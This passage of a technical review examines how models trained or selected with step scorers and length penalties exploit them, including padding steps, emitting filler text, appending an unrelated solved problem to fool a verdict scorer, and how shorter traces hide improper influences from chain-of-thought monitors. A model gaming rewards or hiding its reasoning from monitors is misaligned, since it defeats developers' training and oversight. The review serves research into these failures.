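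The fall did not recur in a larger experiment with about 10 billion possible programs. The weak scorer's choices levelled off, averaging 0.191 at 256 programs and 0.184 at 4,096, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stronger scorer's choices kept improving up to 4,096. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted, in a registered claim, that the weak scorer would collapse, and they report that this prediction failed. Of their ten registered claims in this part of the work, five passed, one passed in part, three failed and one had an invalid test.

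They also had language models judge real code without running it. A weaker judge's choices were 84% as good as a perfect choice with 2 candidates and 73% as good with 32, averaged over 60 problems. For a stronger judge, the drop from 86% to 82% was not statistically significant.

The percentage can fall while the judge's choices are getting better, because the perfect choice also improves as candidates are added. In the simple normal model, if traces had an average quality of 5 instead of 0, the percentage would fall from 95% at 4 traces to 88% at 1,000, even though the quality of the chosen traces would rise throughout. These results are therefore stronger evidence of the ordinary loss from imperfect selection than of a reversal.

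*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests a score for the reasons an AI agent gives for its choices when designing a machine-learning system. The agent might claim, for example, that a particular input matters. The verifier removes that input, retrains the system and records how far accuracy drops. The basic score is the average drop across all the claims.

An average like this rewards leaving out claims that don't matter. If 4 of 10 claims matter and each of those causes a drop of 0.05, the score is 0.020. Deleting one of the other six raises it to 0.022 without changing the system. Deleting a step that makes no progress could raise a reasoning trace's average score in the same way.

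The agent didn't discover this trick on its own. Lee and colleagues increased the verifier's weight far beyond its original setting, but the number of claims did not fall significantly. When they told the agent how the score worked and asked for fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. They attribute the difference largely to the experiment's design. The feedback did not include the number of claims, each search made at most 38 proposals, and the working version of the score grouped some claims together, so deleting one might not change the score. The result is therefore weak evidence that a longer search would also miss the trick.

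Their measure of pressure divides the verifier's average contribution to the objective by the variation in task accuracy. In the original system, the contribution was less than 9% of that variation on every task, so the verifier barely influenced the search and nobody could tell from the results whether the agent would exploit the score. On one task, accuracy fell from 79% to 68% when the verifier was included, but the verifier is unlikely to have caused the fall because it had less influence there than on any other task.

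Giving the agent access to the verifier may have done more harm. When the agent could test claims before committing to them, the share of claims that passed on a credit-scoring task rose from 40% to 50%, but the score on fresh data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from a cap that the scoring rules place on small systems. Lee and colleagues tested one model on six tasks, with three runs per setting, and call their evidence preliminary.

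### Scorers that look better than they are

The selection effect also applies when a developer chooses a scorer. Suppose a team compares 20 scorers on the same 200 labelled traces, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the scorer that does best will appear about 76% accurate, but it will be right 70% of the time on new traces. With 2,000 labelled traces, its apparent accuracy would be about 72%.

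This is ordinary overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is performance on a finite sample, and the goal is performance on everything else. Choosing a threshold also causes overfitting, though usually less, because neighbouring thresholds classify most traces identically and so their errors are strongly correlated. Xia and colleagues, for example, chose their validity cut-off partly by looking at hand checks. A set of labelled traces kept aside until the team has fixed both the scorer and the threshold gives a fairer estimate of performance.

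The same bias can distort the study of over-optimisation. Reddy M and Karmakar's invalid test compared the final quality on each task with the highest of 13 noisy measurements. The highest measurement tends to be a lucky one, so the test would show a decline even if true quality never fell. A developer who picks n from the peak of a measured curve will also tend to overestimate the gain at that n.

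Training a scorer on a small sample causes a different problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, however large the proxy was. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. The threshold may be lower for newer models, but a scorer can't learn about kinds of trace that are missing from its sample. If 1 trace in 100 skips the difficult part of the argument, a random set of 300 labelled traces will contain three such traces on average, with a 5% chance of containing none.

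## How models trained on step scores and length penalties exploit them

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch of traces. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of traces for the same problem, often 16. The training program gives each trace a reward and calculates its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

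The program then makes the tokens in traces with a positive advantage more likely and those in traces with a negative advantage less likely. One round of this is called an update, and a training run has hundreds.

A developer who uses a process reward model must also choose how to combine the step scores, and that choice largely determines which trick the model learns. Suppose the scorer gives a step +1 if it looks right and −1 if it looks wrong. The table applies three ways of combining the scores to four versions of the clinic trace. In the last three versions, the model incorrectly calculates the discount as $10.08, so the total is wrong too.

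| Version of the trace | Sum | Share of steps marked right | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, all right | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| Four steps, wrong discount and total | 0 | 50% | −1 |
| Same mistake, first two steps split into eight | 6 | 80% | −1 |
| Same mistake, everything in one step that the scorer accepts | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model gets a higher reward for splitting the easy steps than for getting the bill right. If the reward is the average, splitting still raises it, but not above the reward for a right solution. Using the minimum removes the gain from splitting, but a single wrong step gets full marks if the scorer misses the mistake.

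### Adding up the scores

Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, sometimes giving less weight to distant ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used its scores this way to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Training collapsed at update 25. By update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training.

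In one of their examples, a nine-step trace began with three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six working steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, and the answer was wrong. If each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later scores, the first planning step gets 2.54, while the first working step gets −0.17 because of the mistakes that follow it, despite its own score of 0.90. Stopping after the planning would have raised the total to 2.71. Models trained on summed scores learned to do roughly that, describing how to solve the problem without solving it.

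Cheng and colleagues' fix, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, so extra good steps can no longer make up for a bad one. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls, which gives the lowest score nearly all the weight. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

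With this change, training on step scores alone remained stable for over 200 updates, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on an answer key. But the change only delayed the failure. At around update 270, the reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. The models had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect whether a solution follows. Using the minimum step score also doesn't penalise missing steps, because the minimum depends only on the worst step present.

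As with ReasonEval's minimum scores, a trace that corrects a mistake keeps the mistake's low score. The check that exposed the mistake earns no credit, because it comes after the worst step. Only a reward for the final answer would favour a trace that fixed its mistake over one that didn't.

Cheng and colleagues added such a reward for a tenth of the training problems. This prevented the collapse over the same period and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the increase comes from AMC23, the test of about 40 questions that also accounted for much of the gain from Prune-on-Logic. On the other four tests, the combined reward averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for step scores alone and 45.3% for the answer key alone. The combination also did best on two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it is smaller than the overall average suggests and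 matters less than the greater stability.

Checking the final answer did not prevent training from collapsing in another run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At update 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive traces that ended in the right answer. These traces passed the answer check, which ignores the reasoning, and by update 365 training had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues then withheld the answer reward from traces that a repetition measure flagged. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed.

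### Averaging the scores

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested several ways of using step scores on the same model. Their scorer writes an explanation for each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and finally gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they tried was

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is yes, otherwise 0)

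The clinic trace with the wrong discount would score 0.20 with its original four steps, and 0.32 if the model split the first two into eight. A right solution would score 1.0 either way, so splitting shouldn't teach the model to prefer wrong answers. But GRPO compares traces only within a group. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong, their scores differ only by the share of correct steps, and the attempt with the most padding gets the largest advantage.

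The models learned to pad their reasoning. One problem took 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, when the model was spreading simple additions over several steps. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. The reward kept rising, but this design had the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

Another design, selective advantage, rewards only the steps marked correct in successful traces and penalises only those marked incorrect in failed ones. This should be fairer, because sound steps in a failed solution are not penalised. It also led to step inflation, but for a different reason. The scorer had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so the model could avoid most of the penalty for a failed solution by writing more than the scorer could check. Rahman and colleagues link the problem to the absence of a penalty on the number of steps, but adding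 one brings in the difficulties of a length penalty. Selective advantage still gave the best accuracy of the four designs, averaging 44.0% across three tests.

A simpler fix is to leave out the scores for individual steps and reward only the scorer's final verdict, which it must still work through the steps to reach. Training this way gave an average of 41.1% on the three tests, compared with 38% for training on an answer key. The advantage remained in a less noisy comparison with six tests and 16 attempts at each problem, where the averages were 45.2% and 41.4%. So a scorer that reads the steps can train a model well, at least on maths problems and with a 7-billion-parameter model.

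Models also learned to exploit the verdict. When Rahman and colleagues left the output format unrestricted, models attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated problem that they could solve. The scorer judged the appended solution and awarded full marks, while accuracy fell almost to zero. Average reward became perfect within 50 to 100 updates with two of the three scorers tested. Requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it closes this loophole, but developers have to notice a trick before they can write a rule against it.

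### Dividing by the number of steps

The opposite exploit appeared under a reward that divides each step's score by the number of steps. A trace with four correct steps earns 1/4 for each step, while a trace that puts everything in one step earns 1.0. Rahman and colleagues found that models trained this way ended up writing single-step solutions, even though the step component made up only a fifth of the training signal.

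The bias comes from subtracting an average once for every step. Dividing the reward among the steps wouldn't cause it alone, because four quarters still add up to 1. Suppose that a group contains two entirely correct traces, one with a single step and one with four. The five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step ends up with (1 − 0.4) ÷ 0.3 = +2. Each step of the longer trace contributes (0.25 − 0.4) ÷ 0.3 = −0.5, and its first step gets the sum of all four contributions, which is −2. Training therefore strengthens the shorter trace and suppresses the longer one.

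The bias favours fewer steps whenever the average is positive, so a model that usually gets its steps right would learn to merge them. If both traces were wrong throughout, every sign would flip and the bias would favour the longer trace.

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted the average reward per step from every step. Their model learned to write a single, extremely long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. They avoided this by averaging over token positions instead, using the maximum permitted length for every trace, so the number of steps no longer affects the amount subtracted.

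Merging can also lead the scorer to reward a step that contains an error. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the scorer still tried to split the single step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward. In the clinic trace, the first part is the count of 72 vials, which would be right even if the discount were wrong.

### Tying the steps to the outcome

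A repeated correct step is still correct, so a scorer that rates each step on its own has no basis for marking it down. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained one model with such a scorer and another with a scorer that compares neighbouring steps. With both scorers, the reward rose quickly but accuracy fell, and the traces grew longer and more repetitive until the repetition measure was close to its maximum.

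Their alternative is to estimate *h*, the probability that a step sends the solution irretrievably wrong, given that it was still on course before. The reward for the step is log(1 − *h*). Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

which is the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. The step rewards therefore add up to something that depends on the outcome, and no step can earn more than zero. Every extra step that carries some risk lowers the product, so padding costs the model reward instead of earning it.

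In reinforcement learning without an answer key, this method averaged 48.5% across six maths tests, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary process reward model and 42.2% for PURE. Training on the answer key alone averaged 43.7%. The smallest tests again exaggerate some differences. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the new method scored 43.3% on its own but 33.3% when Zhang and colleagues added the answer key, and it is hard to see why the key would make the model worse.

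A reward that is never positive could discourage useful checks. Step 5 of the clinic trace can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. In practice the effect seems to have been small, since phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent per 1,000 tokens as training went on. A good scorer would give a sound check an *h* close to zero, so the check would barely lower the total.

The definition of *h* also handles corrected mistakes better than PURE's minimum does. A mistake that the model can still correct has not made the solution irretrievably wrong, and the scorer's training examples count any trace with a right answer as never having gone wrong. The scorer therefore learned from answer keys, although the later reinforcement learning didn't need them. Its output is also a learned estimate, which may be wrong for kinds of trace that its training examples did not include.

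### When a wrong trace earns the most

A wrong solution can earn more than a right one when step scores are added to the reward for a right answer. Suppose each good step earns 1, each bad step loses 1, and a right answer earns 1 more. A right solution with four good steps then earns 5, while a wrong solution with twelve good steps and one bad one earns 11.

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined about 84,000 existing traces for 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labelled 1 or −1. Adding these labels to the answer reward created an incentive to write long, plausible traces with wrong answers. About 30% of the traces with the highest combined reward for their question had the wrong answer.

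A much larger group, 44.8% of all traces, had the right answer but not the highest combined reward. Forbes and colleagues count these as errors too, because a reward based only on the answer would treat all right solutions as equally good. Many of these traces may only have scored lower than another right solution, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. It could still matter for length, because a longer right solution with more good lines will score higher than a shorter one.

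One of the two repairs subtracts a trace's average step score from each of its steps. Scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The adjusted scores still show which steps were better than others, but they add up to zero for every trace, so only the answer can change its overall reward. The other repair lowers the step rewards of wrong solutions and raises those of right ones until no wrong solution can have the highest reward. An earlier repair, DELTA, instead raised the share of all traces that had both a wrong answer and the highest reward from 3.2% to 13.5%.

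Forbes and colleagues prove that neither of their repairs changes which behaviour gets the most reward in the long run. They did not train a model with either repair, so it is unclear how much the repairs would help in a run of a few hundred updates. Both also need an answer key. Once the step scores cannot affect a trace's total reward, a right answer reached by poor reasoning gets as much reward as one reached by good reasoning, which removes part of the reason for scoring steps.

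### Three ways to reward brevity

A length penalty doesn't need a step scorer, so a model can't exploit it with steps that only look right. But the penalty can still push the model to leave out reasoning it needs. Developers have tried several designs, which differ in which traces they push to be shorter.

| Design | Reward | Traces under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 1 if the right answer appears within *L* tokens, otherwise 0 | Right solutions that finish close to the limit or beyond it |
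| Target length | 1 or 0 for the answer, minus α × distance from the target | Any trace that misses the target, in either direction |
| Group-relative | 1 or 0 for the answer, minus α × standard deviations above the group's average length | Any trace longer than other attempts at the same problem |

Suppose that the four-step clinic trace has 80 tokens and the six-step version has 120. A cut-off at 2,000 tokens treats them alike, so it doesn't push the model to drop the check and the caveat. In a method called L1, the user sets a target length, and a target of 120 tokens would favour the longer version. A group-relative penalty would count against the longer version if most of the other attempts stopped at step 4, even though 120 tokens is short. This penalty also keeps pushing the model towards shorter traces, because every group whose traces differ in length has a longest one.

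Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the hard cut-off in *ThinkPrune*. They either kept one limit throughout training or lowered it in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table shows the results of the three-stage training, averaged over four maths tests.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
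| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The first model had not been through reinforcement learning before, so its small gain may come from the extra practice at maths rather than from shorter traces. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model that already had such training, lost 2.5 points. QwQ-32B lost 3.2 points, which amounts to about 22% more wrong answers. These losses are modest for traces roughly half as long, and a developer paying for every token might well accept them. Hou and colleagues also accepted some loss when choosing the final model, since they picked the version with the shortest output whose accuracy on older competition problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

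After training with a 2,000-token cut-off, the models still wrote at length when a problem required it, averaging over 5,000 tokens on AIME problems when Hou and colleagues allowed up to 32,768. For QwQ-32B, though, shortening beyond a certain point caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

Hou and colleagues also measured how often certain phrases appeared per 1,000 tokens in the smallest model's traces. Phrases that signal hesitation became much rarer, those that signal self-verification slightly rarer, and those that signal calculation slightly more common. But the traces for the same problems shrank by more than half, so the number of self-verification phrases per trace must also have fallen by more than half. A reader who relies on finding a check somewhere in the trace would notice the drop per trace, not the change in rate.

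They report that the traces remained readable. As evidence, they show that the text was about as predictable to another model as before, with perplexity going from 1.91 to 1.90 for the smallest model, and they print examples that are easy to follow. This rules out the garbled or mixed-language text that reinforcement learning sometimes produces. But a fluent trace can still omit a step, so this evidence doesn't establish whether a person could find a mistake in the shorter trace.

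### When the penalty applies to wrong answers

A length reward can also make a model so brief that it stops reasoning properly. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model under 11 different rewards. In one series, right answers earned a brevity bonus weighted at 0.3, and wrong answers received a length penalty weighted at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Even with the penalty at 0.01, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% to 65.4% by update 800, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 1,005.

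GRPO's rescaling helps explain how such a small weight could matter. If all the attempts at a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 has as much influence as one of 0.10. If wrong answers receive no length penalty, the attempts all get the same reward and have no effect on training.

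The advantage stays the same size even when the difference in length becomes trivial. Under Lee and colleagues' brevity bonus, two right answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens would have rewards that differ by less than 0.004. In a group of two, rescaling turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths become more alike, but that can't happen, because in a group of 16 the formula never gives an advantage above about 3.9.

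The published formula for these runs penalises short wrong answers most, which would encourage longer ones, but the explanation depends on long wrong answers being penalised most. One of the two must be misstated. The penalty also may not have caused this collapse. Lee and colleagues ran the same setup twice without any penalty on wrong answers, and one of those runs collapsed in almost the same way, with 67.8% accuracy and 970 tokens at update 800.

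The comparison across all their designs is more convincing. All eight runs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed. Only one collapsed among the six runs that limited length rewards to right answers, used a simple threshold or had no length reward. The groups differ in other ways, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The gap also fits the results of ThinkPrune, whose cut-off gives every wrong answer zero reward regardless of length.

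### What rewarding only correct answers leaves unsolved

If only right answers earn the length reward, a model gains nothing by giving up quickly on a hard problem. It can still cut too much of its reasoning on problems it can solve, as it did in the collapsed run that had no penalty on wrong answers. When every attempt in a group is right, the shortest gets the largest advantage, even if it was short because the model skipped a check and got lucky.

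The run that Lee and colleagues describe as stable also lost more accuracy than its MATH500 result suggests. On MATH500, its accuracy fell only slightly, to 84.4%, while it used 59% fewer tokens. But its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025.

Their fix, ACOER, rewards brevity only when the answer is right and adds two adjustments. It sets a token budget at 85% of the recent average length of right answers. It also varies the weight of the brevity bonus, which starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over the last 100 updates. Because the budget is always below the recent average, it keeps pushing traces to get shorter until it reaches a fixed minimum, so preventing a collapse depends mostly on the weight adjustment.

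With ACOER, accuracy on MATH500 was 88.4% and traces were 62% shorter, while accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3%. Some of the shortening would probably have happened without a brevity bonus, because training on accuracy alone shortened traces by 26%. That training cut each trace off at 8,192 thinking tokens, which acts as a loose length limit. With ACOER, accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, but held steady or rose slightly on the other four.

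Lee and colleagues tested only one small model and apparently ran ACOER once. One of the two runs with a plain correct-only reward also remained stable on MATH500, so a single successful ACOER run is limited evidence that the adjustments prevent collapse. The brake responds only to final answers. If the model stopped writing caveats like step 6 of the clinic trace, accuracy would stay the same and the brake would let the pressure for brevity keep growing.

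## What shorter traces lose besides accuracy

Three studies from 2026 tested whether shortening traces causes losses that accuracy doesn't measure. Two examined how well shortened traces explain the model's answers, and the third examined whether shortening changes the model's behaviour, such as how it responds to harmful requests.

### Predicting the model's other answers

If a trace is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure called normalised simulatability gain. The observer is another language model. It sees a question, the model's answer and a second, similar question, and predicts how the model will answer the second one. It does this once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. If the observer's accuracy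 is *a* without the explanation and *b* with it,

gain = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

A gain of 100% means that the explanation removed all of the observer's errors. A negative gain means that it misled the observer.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied this measure to three open models before and after length training, using the trace as the explanation. They trained the models on about 2,200 competition maths problems with ThinkPrune's hard cut-off, a group-relative length reward, or L1's target length set to 512, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens, for 15 settings in total.

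The test questions came from seven datasets, none of them about maths. In six, the model predicted something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. In the seventh, it chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The second question was always a real case from the same dataset, perhaps a patient who differed from the first only in having a higher genetic risk.

Before length training, the observers predicted Olmo3-7B's answers correctly 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it. The trace removed 13.7 of the 35.8 points of error, a gain of 38.4%. After L1 training, the gain fell to about 21%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, including those in the third and fifth rows of this table.

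| Model and training | Traces shorter by | Gain | Consistency | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, group-relative | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% | 92% → 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% → 29.6% | 90.9% → 91.3% | 92% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% | 89.1% → 84.9% | 89% → 90% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% → 38.5% | 91.9% → 91.5% | 92% → 93% |
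| Olmo3-7B, L1 (1,000 tokens) | about 70% | 38.4% → 21.3% | 91.9% → 84.4% | 92% → 71% |

Shortening traces did not always reduce the gain, and the shortest traces were not always the least helpful. With L1 on Qwen3-8B, the gain largely remained at the 512-token target (30.6%) but fell to 25.3% at the 3,000-token target.

The large losses on Olmo3-7B call for some caution because the L1 training seems to have partly failed. The model hardly responded to the length target, averaging 1,231 tokens on MATH500 when asked for 512 and 1,422 when asked for 3,000. Its accuracy also fell by more than 20 points, so a developer would probably have rejected it anyway. The result for Qwen3-4B with the group-relative reward is more worrying because its MATH500 accuracy didn't fall. A team that tested only maths would not have noticed that the traces had become a worse guide to the model's decisions.

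### A less predictable model

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to inconsistency in the model's answers rather than to the text of its traces. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time and "no" the other 40%, no observer can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time on average, however good the trace. They measured consistency by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many matched the most common one. They then calculated the gain of an ideal observer that always predicts that answer.

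A small drop in consistency greatly reduces the highest possible gain. With L1 and a 3,000-token target, Olmo3-7B's consistency fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, and the highest possible gain fell from 73.0% to 47.1%.

In diabetes prediction, for example, Olmo3-7B relied on the patient's glucose level before training. It answered "yes" for every patient in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

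Across the 15 settings, the change in gain correlated strongly with the change in consistency (ρ = 0.87) and only weakly with the change in trace length (ρ = 0.46). Part of the stronger correlation is built in, because consistency limits the maximum gain. A more informative calculation assumes that a model's traces achieve the same fraction of the maximum gain after training as before. On that assumption, the fall in the maximum explains more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where the gain fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens. In those cases, the traces themselves probably became less informative.

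It isn't clear why length training would make answers less consistent. Perhaps checking catches random slips and so makes a model's answers more uniform, which would mean that a model that checks less varies more. That can't be the whole explanation, because consistency sometimes improved. On a bank marketing dataset, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and the gain rose by around 20 points.

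Length training often made the traces more misleading when the difference between the two questions changed the model's answer. Even before training, reading the trace lowered observers' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 points. Training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one pair of patients who differed only in genetic risk, the original Olmo3-7B dismissed genetic risk in its trace for the first patient and concentrated on glucose. All three observers therefore expected the same answer for the second patient, but the model changed it. An explanation would be most useful in such cases, because the observer needs to know what would make the model decide differently.

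### Detecting an influence on the answer

Monitors often have a narrower job than predicting a model's decisions, such as finding out whether something improper influenced an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a cue to the model's input, then showing DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the trace and asking whether the cue had affected the answer.

In one test, the cue was about the user's opinions, to see whether the model would adapt its answer to please the user. The cue was either a plain description or something the model had to interpret, such as emails or browsing history. In the other test, the researchers added a sentence supporting a wrong option to 150 medical questions, for example a claim that most of the model's colleagues believed that option was correct.

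The monitorability score runs from 0 to 1 and allows for the fact that a model would sometimes have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose a model gives that answer 50% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. Then at least 30 of every 50 suggested answers given with the cue, or 60%, are due to the cue. A monitor that flags 45% of all the suggested answers given with the cue gets 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75 for detection. If it also correctly clears 90% of the traces without a cue and 90% of those where the model didn't follow the cue, the final score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

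With the cue about the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views.

The medical cues usually became only slightly harder to detect, with most of the trained models losing 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a 512-token target, where all three models lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. At the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B produced longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

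This setting also lowered MATH500 accuracy from around 90% to just under 70% in all three models, so a developer would have had another reason to avoid it. The more moderate settings kept accuracy high and mostly kept the influences visible too.

The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. Some of Qwen3-8B's shortened traces stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training. The share of Qwen3-4B's traces that mentioned the cue but treated it as confirmation of a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The scoring rules count these traces as failures to reveal the influence, though a person who read that the model's colleagues had "correctly" identified the diagnosis might still be suspicious.

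A model can become easier to influence while its monitorability score stays steady. Telling Olmo3-7B that doctors most often chose a particular wrong diagnosis raised the probability of that answer by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 points after training with the group-relative reward. A monitor could be just as good at detecting each case and still have many more cases to detect. Length training did not, however, make the models more likely to adapt their answers to the user's opinions.

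### When part of the argument is missing

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how much of the reasoning remains in shortened traces. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter traces for 200 steps, penalising length only when every attempt at a problem was right. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then scored each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, using the definitions from Emmons and colleagues. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two, so a clear trace with a large gap in its reasoning can't get full marks.

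The table gives the results for GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (a broad test covering 14 subjects).

| Test | Combined score | Coverage | Median trace in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 → 3.480 | 3.670 → 3.235 | 881 → 261 | 50.4% → 44.3% |
| AIME | 3.869 → 3.628 | 3.783 → 3.413 | 2,646 → 1,255 | 77.9% → 58.8% |
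| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 → 3.872 | 3.927 → 3.793 | 258 → 89 | 78.6% → 75.5% |

Coverage fell more than the combined score on every test, which implies that legibility fell less. The traces left out more of the argument, but a reader could still follow most of what was there. Some traces were much worse than average. Anwar and colleagues sampled four traces for each question, and the average coverage of the worst of the four fell from 3.439 to 2.793 on GPQA-Diamond.

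The first cuts lowered the score less per token than later ones. In the first 100 training steps, the median GPQA-Diamond trace lost 514 tokens and the combined score fell by 0.177. In the next 100, the trace lost 106 tokens and the score fell by 0.137, nearly four times as much per token. The other two tests follow the same pattern. This would be expected if a long trace contains a lot of repetition that a model can drop with little effect on the score before it has to leave out parts of the argument.

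Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points after compression, which is more than the slight effect Anwar and colleagues describe. The loss of coverage may be partly the same problem as the loss of accuracy, because a model that skips a calculation and guesses leaves a gap in its trace and is more likely to get the answer wrong. The absolute scores also seem to depend on details of the evaluation. Elsewhere in the paper, some of the same models score about 0.18 lower on GPQA-Diamond, although the differences between models are similar.

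Another measurement suggests that training removed important passages along with unimportant ones. Anwar and colleagues cut each trace at regular points, let the model continue from each point many times, and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Compression shortened the average GPQA-Diamond trace from 71 sentences to 24. The share of passages that mattered went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. That share should have risen if compression had removed mainly unimportant text.

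### Enough for the answer, not enough for a monitor

GPT-OSS-120B's GPQA-Diamond traces lost coverage when they became 70% shorter, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that an equally large cut did little to hide the influence of a user's opinions. The comparison is not exact because the models and training methods differ. Most of the contrast probably comes from what each study measured, since a trace can mention an influence in a single sentence but needs every step of the argument for full coverage.

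In the clinic's case, suppose the contract doesn't specify what the discount covers and the model relies on an email from the supplier. A one-line trace such as "The supplier's email says 10% off everything, so $97.20" reveals the email's influence but omits the calculation, which steps 1 to 4 include without mentioning the email. A monitor looking for outside influence would do well with the one-line trace, while a judge of coverage would probably prefer the four steps.

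The example also shows why reasoning that is sufficient for the task may not be sufficient for a monitor. To get the answer right, the model only has to distinguish between situations that lead to different totals. The total is $97.20 whether the model took the discount from the contract or from an unverified email, so grading against an answer key gives both traces the same reward. A monitor may need to know which source the model used, but with a length penalty, the model gets a higher reward for leaving it out.

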